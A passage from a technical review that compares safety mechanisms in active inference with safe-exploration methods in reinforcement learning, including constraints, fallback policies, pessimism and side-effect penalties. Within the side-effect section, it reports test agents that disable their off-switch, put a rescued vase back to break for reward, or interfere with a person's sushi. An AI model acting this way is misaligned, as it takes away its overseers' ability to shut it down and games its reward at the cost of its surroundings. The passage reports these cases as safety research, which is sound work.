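In *Learning-Based Robust Control*, Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a robot arm. Their agent combines DR-FREE with maximum diffusion and learns its model and costs from experience. The table shows results for a task in which the arm had to pick up an object and put it down while staying at least seven centimetres from the centre of each obstacle. Each row covers five trials.

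| Radius, as a multiple of the default | Success rate | Average cost, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 60% | 9.50 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 56.8 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 148 |

The default radius is the divergence between the goal and the learned forecast, so scaling it up strengthens the pull towards the goal. Here, protection made the arm more efficient but no more successful. The benefit was clearer on a simulated running robot, where the protected agent reached its goal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 6 for plain maximum diffusion. Jesawada and colleagues also moved a controller trained in simulation to a real arm without further tuning. The arm carried a cube straight across an empty table and lifted it over an obstacle when there was one.

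Their theorem extends the protection to errors in the costs that a designer writes down. If the true cost of a step may differ from the written one by up to Δ, and the model tracks the running total with noise of standard deviation σ, then adding Δ²/(2σ²) to the radius covers the error. With σ at 1, an error of 2 requires 2 more nats, while an error of 1,000, such as treating a disaster as neutral, requires 500,000. The table suggests what a radius that large can do. The theorem guarantees only the best policy for the worst case in the set, and that case may still include a collision.

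### Uncertainty about the goal

DR-FREE varies the environment and keeps the reference distribution fixed. In *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity* (Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo, 2026), the agent knows how its environment behaves but is unsure about the reference distribution, or *generative model*, which may simply describe the state the agent should reach. The agent therefore plans for the worst reference distribution within a radius of the nominal one.

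This calculation is harder because the single-variable shortcut no longer works. Finding the best policy provably requires solving a non-convex problem, which can have several local solutions. The method rewrites this problem as the difference between two convex functions and applies a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which solves a series of linear problems and improves the result at each step. According to the theorem, the algorithm converges to a solution, but the proof shows only that it converges to points where no small step helps, and in a non-convex problem such a point need not be the worst case.

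This kind of protection gives the hospital robot a strong aversion to falling. The robot's preferences already make a fall so improbable that removing it changes them by only about a millionth of a nat. Almost any radius therefore includes preferences under which a fall is arbitrarily close to forbidden, so the penalty for a possible fall has no upper limit. The method keeps the penalty finite by assuming that no probability can shrink below a fixed fraction of its nominal value. If that fraction were one thousandth, a certain fall would incur 6.9 extra nats. This would make the robot avoid falls that it foresees, but it would not keep it off the polished ramp, where its model predicts almost none.

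The only test is a simulated pendulum that the agent has to balance upright. The agent kept it stable across 100 runs, with a radius that grew when the pendulum moved faster or needed more torque. There was no comparison with an unprotected agent, so the test shows that the method can control a pendulum but not that the protection helped.

### A limit on leaving the safe region

The earlier *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) puts the safety requirement into the agent's planning as a *chance constraint*. A designer defines a safe region and limits the probability of leaving it, much as constrained reinforcement learning limits harm.

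The agent first forecasts its future state as usual. If the forecast puts less than the permitted probability outside the safe region, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise the agent rescales the forecast. Suppose the limit is 1% and the forecast puts 90% of the probability inside the region. The agent multiplies the probabilities inside by 1.1 and those outside by 0.1, leaving exactly 1% outside. It then works backwards to the actions that would produce this corrected forecast, and repeats the process until the plan stops changing.

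In the example, a drone has to stay above a height of 1 while a random wind pushes it up and down. The wind's variance is 0.2, so if the wind averages zero and the drone looks one step ahead, it must climb whenever it is below about 2.04. The comparison drone had an ordinary preference distribution, a bell curve centred on a height of 2 with 1% of its probability below 1.

In 10,000 simulated flights, the constrained drone mostly kept its violation rate below 1%, even during a downdraught, while the drone with a preferred height of 2 regularly exceeded 1%. A preference sets a target but does not limit what happens. Even if the second drone aims exactly at 2, the wind takes it below 1 on about 1.3% of steps. It also wastes effort by descending whenever it is above 2, while the constrained drone does nothing once it is high enough.

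The constraint can conflict with the agent's other preferences. When the researchers added a preference for gentle movements, the drone corrected its height more gradually but stayed in the unsafe region longer. A designer who wants the limit to hold strictly therefore has to allow abrupt corrections. The limit also applies to each step separately, so a drone that ran a 1% risk on each of 100 independent steps would have a 63% chance of leaving the safe region at least once.

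The probability in a chance constraint also comes from the agent's model. van de Laar and colleagues gave the drone the correct average and variance of the wind. If the standard deviation of the gusts were twice what the drone believed, a drone keeping its usual margin would fall below the safe height on about 12% of steps while still forecasting 1%. The researchers also did not test the constraint against curiosity. They used a different measure, the Bethe free energy, because standard algorithms can minimise it, but it contains no bonus for information.

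### Repair, extension or a richer prior

Researchers have thus added explicit protection to agents that minimise free energy. Van de Laar and colleagues present the chance constraint as filling a gap, writing that active inference "lacks certain desirable features" of an established control method. Shafiei and colleagues (2025) present DR-FREE as a generalisation of active inference, which is the special case where the model is right. But they also conclude from their experiments that agents in open environments need built-in robustness mechanisms. There would have been little reason to add one if the ordinary theory already provided enough caution for such environments. The experiments do not show that agents minimising G are reckless when the model is right.

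A defender of the ordinary theory could reply that the hospital robot's fault was being certain of its model. A good Bayesian agent would have a prior over many possible models, including one in which the ramp is slippery. Shafiei and colleagues come close to this view when they describe DR-FREE as "robust Bayesian model averaging", in which the divergence from the trained model supplies the prior.

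A richer prior would help the robot learn. If the robot assigned a 1% probability to the ramp being slippery, with a 30% fall rate, a single fall would raise that probability to 99.97%. But the prior would not prevent the first fall. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of a fall is 0.3%, which raises the ramp's risk from 0.105 to 0.126 nats. The novelty of finding out whether the ramp is slippery then takes 0.014 off the ramp's score. The robot would have to put the probability of a slippery ramp at about two thirds for the lift to score better.

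A designer could give the robot such a pessimistic prior, and for a single decision it could lead to the same choice as planning for the worst case. But choosing that prior would be as much an added safety measure as choosing a radius. A single prior also cannot replace worst-case planning in every decision, because none would lead an expected-utility maximiser to avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn whichever colour wins.

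## Safe exploration in reinforcement learning, compared term by term

A reward maximiser is only as cautious as its reward function makes it, so reinforcement learning researchers have long treated caution as something they must add. They have built different mechanisms for different dangers, and most of these either can be compared with a particular term of expected free energy (G) or address a danger for which G has no term.

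### A cap instead of a price

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, start from the standard formulation, the *constrained Markov decision process*. The designer writes a reward function and a separate cost function that counts harm, for example 1 for every collision, and sets a limit d. The agent then looks for the policy π that solves

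maximise E[total reward | π] subject to E[total cost | π] ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is to give harm a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and maximise E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − d). For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reward maximisation with a penalty of λ for each unit of harm. An active inference designer can write the same penalty into the preference distribution by setting log P(o) to reward − λ × cost, plus a constant. If a disaster counts as one unit of harm and lies 20 nats below neutral, λ is 20. The constrained algorithm keeps adjusting λ until the cap holds, whereas the log-preference stays fixed.

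Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 on a fast route, where it collides on 5% of trips, and 6 on a slow route, where it never collides. Collisions are capped at 1% of trips. With a penalty of λ per collision, the fast route scores 10 − 0.05λ, so the robot prefers it until λ reaches 80, where the two routes tie. The best policy within the cap takes the fast route on one trip in five, which gives a 1% collision rate and an average reward of 6.8.

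Now suppose the robot moves to a quieter building, where the fast route leads to a collision on only 2% of trips. With λ fixed at 80, the fast route scores 8.4, so the robot always takes it and collides twice as often as the cap allows. The constrained algorithm would raise λ to 200 and use the fast route half the time, for an average reward of 8. A fixed λ thus leads to different amounts of harm in different environments. If the designer also adds a bonus for information, a fixed log-preference lets the agent cause more harm to gain it, whereas the multiplier rises until the extra harm is gone. Chance constraints have a similar advantage over preferences, as van de Laar and colleagues found with their drones.

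The cap limits an average, so an agent can stay within it despite a few terrible runs if most are harmless. Somebody also has to write the cost function, which Li and colleagues argue is often impractical even with dedicated engineering. They instead learn it from annotators, who look at two recorded runs, pick the better one, and label each run safe or unsafe.

Comparisons show the order of the costs more reliably than their size. If 95 runs out of 100 cost 1 each and the other five cost 100 each, the average is 5.95. A model that ranks every run correctly but estimates the five bad ones at 10 would put the average at 1.45, and the agent would wrongly conclude that it was under a cap of 3. Li and colleagues note that real costs often have such long tails because one accident leads to another. Their method therefore pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs above a margin, and in benchmark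 tests it did better than earlier methods on both safety and reward. Log-preferences need the same care, because ranking the outcomes doesn't specify how much harm the agent may trade for a reward.

### Staying safe while learning

A *primal-dual* algorithm finds the multiplier by raising it when the measured cost exceeds the cap and lowering it otherwise. If the multiplier starts too low, the algorithm raises it only after the agent has exceeded the cap. Exceeding the cap is harmless in a simulator but can cause damage on a road.

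A model of the world helps an agent explore safely. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) observes that model-free learners must visit dangerous states before they learn to avoid them, while active inference agents can estimate the danger and plan around it. The paper says model-based reinforcement learning can do this too, so the advantage comes from the model and does not require G. A model protects an agent only from dangers it can locate, which is why the active inference agent on the frozen lake still fell through the ice.

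Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with this by giving the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. Their method, SOOPER, needs a cost function, a budget for total cost, and a policy that is already safe but may perform poorly. Engineers can train that policy in an imperfect simulator or on recorded data. SOOPER then repeats these steps:

1. It trains several neural networks to predict what each action will do. Where they disagree, it treats the prediction as uncertain.
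2. Before each real action, it adds up the cost so far and the predicted cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. The prediction includes a surcharge for uncertainty.
3. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.
4. Between episodes, the agent practises inside its learned model, where it can do no harm. A practice run ends at the point where the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned from there.

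Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. On familiar ground, it expects a manoeuvre to add 3, and the total of 9 is acceptable. If the networks disagree about the surface and this adds a surcharge of 2, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. Because practice runs end with that policy's modest reward, the agent has a reason to find manoeuvres that bring more reward and stay within the budget.

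The agent also gets a bonus for actions whose results the networks predict differently. The data it collects from these actions reduces the uncertainty penalty, so manoeuvres that used to exceed the safety limit become acceptable.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) had already combined optimism about unknown dynamics with pessimism about safety, but it ignores reward during its initial exploration phase, so it may perform badly until this phase ends.

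The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier safe-exploration method, and two constrained solvers that do not guarantee safety during learning. Agents started from policies trained under the wrong dynamics and continued learning under the right ones. SOOPER stayed within its constraints on all five tasks and matched or outperformed every other method that also did so. It also learned to swing up a pole from 64-by-64-pixel images. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the starting policy's reward while staying within the constraint. These results were averaged over five repetitions.

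The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known limits, simple noise, and an uncertainty estimate that contains the truth. The neural networks in the experiments are not guaranteed to provide such an estimate. If engineers had trained all of the hospital robot's networks before the cleaner polished the ramp, the networks' predictions would agree and there would be no surcharge. The guarantee also covers only the average cost per episode. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states, and learning without resets, to future work.

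### Where curiosity is allowed

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) aim for zero violations instead of a low average. Their *uncertain model* gives a set of possible next states for every state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every possible next state also has an action inside the zone. An agent that stays in the zone always has a safe action, provided that the model's sets include the true next state.

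To expand the zone, the agent must learn about places it has not visited, which Yang and colleagues prove is impossible without some assumption of continuity. Suppose a push moves a robot 10 cm at one spot, and its designers know that the effect of a push changes by at most 1 cm for every 10 cm of floor. Thirty centimetres further on, a push could move it between 7 and 13 cm. If there is a drop 12 cm beyond that point, the push is outside the zone. But the robot can safely try a push at 20 cm. If it moves 10 cm there too, the range at 30 cm narrows to between 9 and 11 cm, and the push there joins the zone.

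Yang and colleagues alternate between finding the largest zone for the current model and the least uncertain model for the current zone. They prove that the zone never shrinks and the uncertainty never grows, until neither can improve. On classic control tasks, their algorithm reached this point within a few iterations without violating a constraint. It relies on an approximation because finding the least uncertain model exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. The theory also assumes a deterministic world, and the designers must supply an initial model wide enough to contain the truth.

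These methods make an agent cautious by making it pessimistic about whatever it does not know, and they let it be curious only where the worst plausible result is acceptable. SOOPER uses the same uncertainty estimate to raise the predicted cost in the check that decides whether the agent may act, and to raise the reward in the objective that the agent maximises. G only rewards uncertainty about the model, and DR-FREE only penalises it.

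### Real aversion to gambles and unknown odds

A cap on expected cost does not make an agent averse to risk in the economic sense, because expected cost does not depend on the spread of outcomes. *Conditional value at risk* does depend on spread. It is the average payoff in the worst cases, and the designer chooses what fraction of cases to count. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 with probability 5%, and a safe option pays 3. The gamble averages 4.5, so a reward maximiser takes it. The worst tenth of cases consists of the 5% that lose 100 and another 5% that win 10, so its average is −45, and an agent that maximises this average takes the safe option. It would take the gamble only if the designer had it count more than about 79% of cases.

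If log-preferences are proportional to payoff, the gamble scores better under the outcome form of G by at least 1.5, the difference between the averages, and by more if the result is informative.

In 2022, Grau-Moya and colleagues described a different approach, in which agents learn their attitude to uncertainty through experience. They trained networks with memory on many small tasks, a method called *meta-learning*. To produce risk aversion, the simulator multiplied the probability of each outcome by exp(β × value), where the value was the agent's own estimate and β was negative, so bad results came up more often than their true probabilities implied. With β = −1, an urn with five marbles worth +1 and five worth −1 would produce a loss on 88% of draws and average −0.76 instead of 0. An agent that learns these odds prefers a certain 0 to the urn. To a first approximation, the agent values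 each option at its mean plus β times its variance.

Grau-Moya and colleagues used a second layer of training to produce ambiguity aversion. They first trained 20 agents on urns with familiar colours, and the agents' estimates diverged when a new colour appeared. They then trained another agent, which saw only the first 20 agents' estimates, on blue marbles that turned out to be bad. This agent later avoided yellow marbles, which none of the agents had seen before. If the blue marbles had been good, it sought out the yellow ones. In a grid world, the cautious version also picked up slightly fewer of the marbles it knew to be good.

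These were small demonstrations, but they show that the same architecture can produce either ambiguity aversion or ambiguity seeking, depending on the training tasks the designer chooses. In the outcome form of G, the direction of the preference is fixed and favours the unknown urn.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter took pessimism furthest, in theoretical work from 2020. Their agent keeps a large collection of possible world models, selects the most plausible ones until they account for a chosen share of its belief, and judges each plan by the selected model in which that plan does worst. Such an agent would hardly explore on its own, so at any step it may hand control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it also has a high probability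 of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent would need far too much computation to build, but like SOOPER, it learns from a safe source and exceeds it only where it has enough evidence to do so.

All of these methods protect the agent's own payoff. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that penalising risk does not stop an agent from damaging its surroundings if the reward function leaves the damage out.

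### Keeping a way back

Most exploration algorithms come with proofs that they will find a good policy, and most of these proofs assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because it cannot return to flying afterwards.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns the assumption into a requirement. A plan is safe at level δ if, whenever someone stops the agent, it could still get home with probability at least δ. Entering the closed room from the earlier example would fail this test at any level above zero. The agent must also be able to follow the return plan using only what it knows. If it enters a place with two exits and cannot tell which one leads home, a way back exists in every possible version of the world, but the agent may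 still take the wrong exit.

Checking this requirement exactly is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that is quicker to compute. Their method plans with the average of the agent's beliefs and subtracts a correction for uncertainty. The correction can be too large. In one grid world, where the agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level, the method estimated a 40% chance that one move would strand the agent, when the chance was 20%.

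They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its exploration bonus approximated how much its measurements would reduce its uncertainty about the terrain, so it explored for much the same reason as an active inference agent.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per step, in seconds |
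|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. So caution about irreversible moves helped even an agent interested only in information. But the strictest level did not give the best result in the table, and a 30% chance of losing a rover is high. The published algorithm also replans after every step and treats the current position as the new home, so over a long journey the chance of getting back to the landing site could fall below the chosen level. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied a 98% requirement to the average terrain without the correction, the rover did as badly as with no requirement.

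*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) studies an agent that has to learn which places are dangerous, and adds the condition that each step must itself be safe. In a test on a smaller patch of Martian terrain, a rover that ignored the return journey quickly reached a place with no safe path out. A rover that considered only the return journey treated every place as reachable, including dangerous ones. The method with both conditions stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80% of the area it could reach safely.

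### Penalising side effects

Whether an agent can return to its starting state is a crude test of damage. Once the agent has broken a vase and can never restore that state, breaking a hundred more doesn't change the result of the test. A rule that forbids any irreversible change would also stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues penalize actions that make other states harder to reach. Their *relative reachability* penalty compares the state after the action with a baseline state and averages the loss of reachability over all states. If an action makes 30 out of 100 states unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable, the penalty is 0.3. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

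In three small grid worlds, the agent's behaviour depends on the baseline and on the penalty. In the first, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it, because eating it is irreversible. In the second, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would break at the end of a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it rescues the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems. In the third, the agent can push a box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. It learned to take the longer route with relative reachability, but not with a simpler penalty for losing the ability to return, which gave both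 pushes the same score.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses goals instead of states. Its method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals, each defined by a reward function, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. If the extra goals are worth 100 in total when the agent does nothing and an action changes this by 40, the penalty is 0.4 times a weight. The extra goals can be random. The experiments normally used 30, but five were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects.

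Their planning agent passed all five tests. It did not wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet from reaching someone. An ordinary reward learner failed the first three. The off-switch result depends on penalising gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off would gain much ability by disabling the switch, so a penalty on losses alone does not deter it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same when they compared the agent's world with one in which it never acted.

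Both methods depend on the weight. If it is above 1, Turner's agent never finishes its task, because finishing ends the episode and the agent's ability to pursue any of the extra goals. If it is too low, the side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the weight until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weight while the agent operates, with a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This brings the method closer to the constrained decision process, where the designer sets an acceptable amount of harm and the algorithm finds the corresponding weight.

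Neither penalty protects the surroundings during training. Turner's learning agent moved at random for its first 4,000 episodes, and the planners in the comparison had perfect models. Krakovna and colleagues also chose each weight by checking the agent's behaviour against the designer's true wishes, which a real designer could do only after seeing the damage. Doing nothing is also not always a safe baseline. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent compared with that baseline receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

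G has no term for lost options, as in the closed room example, and no term that compares outcomes with what would have happened without the agent. If the preferences give equal probability to a whole vase and a broken one, the agent has no reason to walk around the vase. If the agent is also unsure whether the shelf is loose, walking into it gives up to 0.693 nats of information gain. A designer could add a preference for whole vases, but would need to do the same for everything else in the room.

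Empowerment, which some active inference researchers expect agents to gain as a by-product, would be only a partial substitute. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent maximising it would also interfere with irreversible events it should leave alone, such as someone eating the sushi. If an agent were instead penalised for losing empowerment, it could swap the sushi for a vase without being penalised, since it would have as many options as before.

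### The methods side by side

The table lists each method's penalty and its drawback. "Harm bounded during learning" means the method guarantees, under its own assumptions, a limit on harm even before the agent has finished learning.

| Method | What it penalises | Harm bounded during learning? | What people must specify | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Unpreferred results, plus sensor noise in the state form | No | Preference distribution and model structure | Detours for information that may be useless |
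| Constrained decision process | Average cost above a cap | No | Cost function and cap | Reward given up to meet the cap |
| Fallback policy, Wendl and colleagues | Predicted cost over budget, with a surcharge for uncertainty | Yes, on average per episode | Cost function, budget and a safe starting policy | Modest rewards until the model improves |
| Feasible zone, Yang and colleagues | Any action that might lead out of the zone | Yes, with no violations | Constraint, first model and smoothness limit | Good options outside the zone stay out of reach |
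| Conditional value at risk | Bad results in the worst cases | No | Payoffs and the fraction of cases to count | Lower average payoff |
| Meta-learned aversion, Grau-Moya and colleagues | Variance, or disagreement between agents | No | Training tasks and degree of aversion | Some good options missed |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Low reward in the worst plausible world | Yes, for unprecedented events | Mentor, class of models and degree of pessimism | The mentor's time, and impractical computation |
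| Preserving return, Moldovan and Abbeel | Plans that may lose the way home | Yes, up to a chosen probability | Prior beliefs and safety level | Three to seven times the planning time |
| Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues | States put out of reach | No | Baseline and weight | Too much computation beyond small grids |
| Attainable utility, Turner and colleagues | Changes in the ability to pursue other goals | No | Extra goals, a do-nothing action and weight | Unfinished tasks if the weight is too high |

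The methods that bound harm during learning all require a starting point that is safe or approximately correct, such as a cautious policy, a mentor, or a model whose uncertainty range includes the real environment. Active inference has no equivalent requirement, so it is easier to apply but doesn't guarantee a bound on harm.

Active inference has advantages that the table leaves out. It covers perception, planning and exploration with one family of objectives, whereas an engineer who wanted every protection in the table would have to combine several algorithms and tune their relative weights. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* argues that robots often fail at the interfaces between separately trained modules. It also argues that a standard reward learner has no principled way to resolve uncertainty about whether its reward function is correct, because the reward lies outside its model.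 An active inference agent's preferences are part of its model, so it can in principle learn about them like anything else in the model.

Preferences that a designer writes down as probabilities are easy to inspect, although a cost function and a cap are no harder to read. Learning preferences from experience has a drawback for safety, because people then have to check what the agent has learned, and some agents on the frozen lake learned to prefer the holes.

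The outcome form of G also assigns no information value to pure sensor noise, unlike a crude bonus for surprise. But SOOPER's bonus has a similar property because it depends on disagreement between networks. That disagreement should fade as data accumulate, even if the outcome stays random, whereas G's bonus for the clearly seen coin never fades.

No published study appears to compare an active inference agent with a safe-exploration method on a shared safety benchmark. The reinforcement learners on the frozen lake had no safety mechanism, and both drones in the chance-constraint test were active inference agents. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* reports no benchmark comparisons and says that the engineering case for active inference is still largely unvalidated.

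Such a test would be feasible because SafetyGym, one of the benchmarks Wendl and colleagues used, already has a cost signal separate from the reward. Researchers could give an active inference agent and SOOPER the same recorded data to start from, turn the cost signal into log-preferences at several strengths, and count the harm each agent does from its first step onward.
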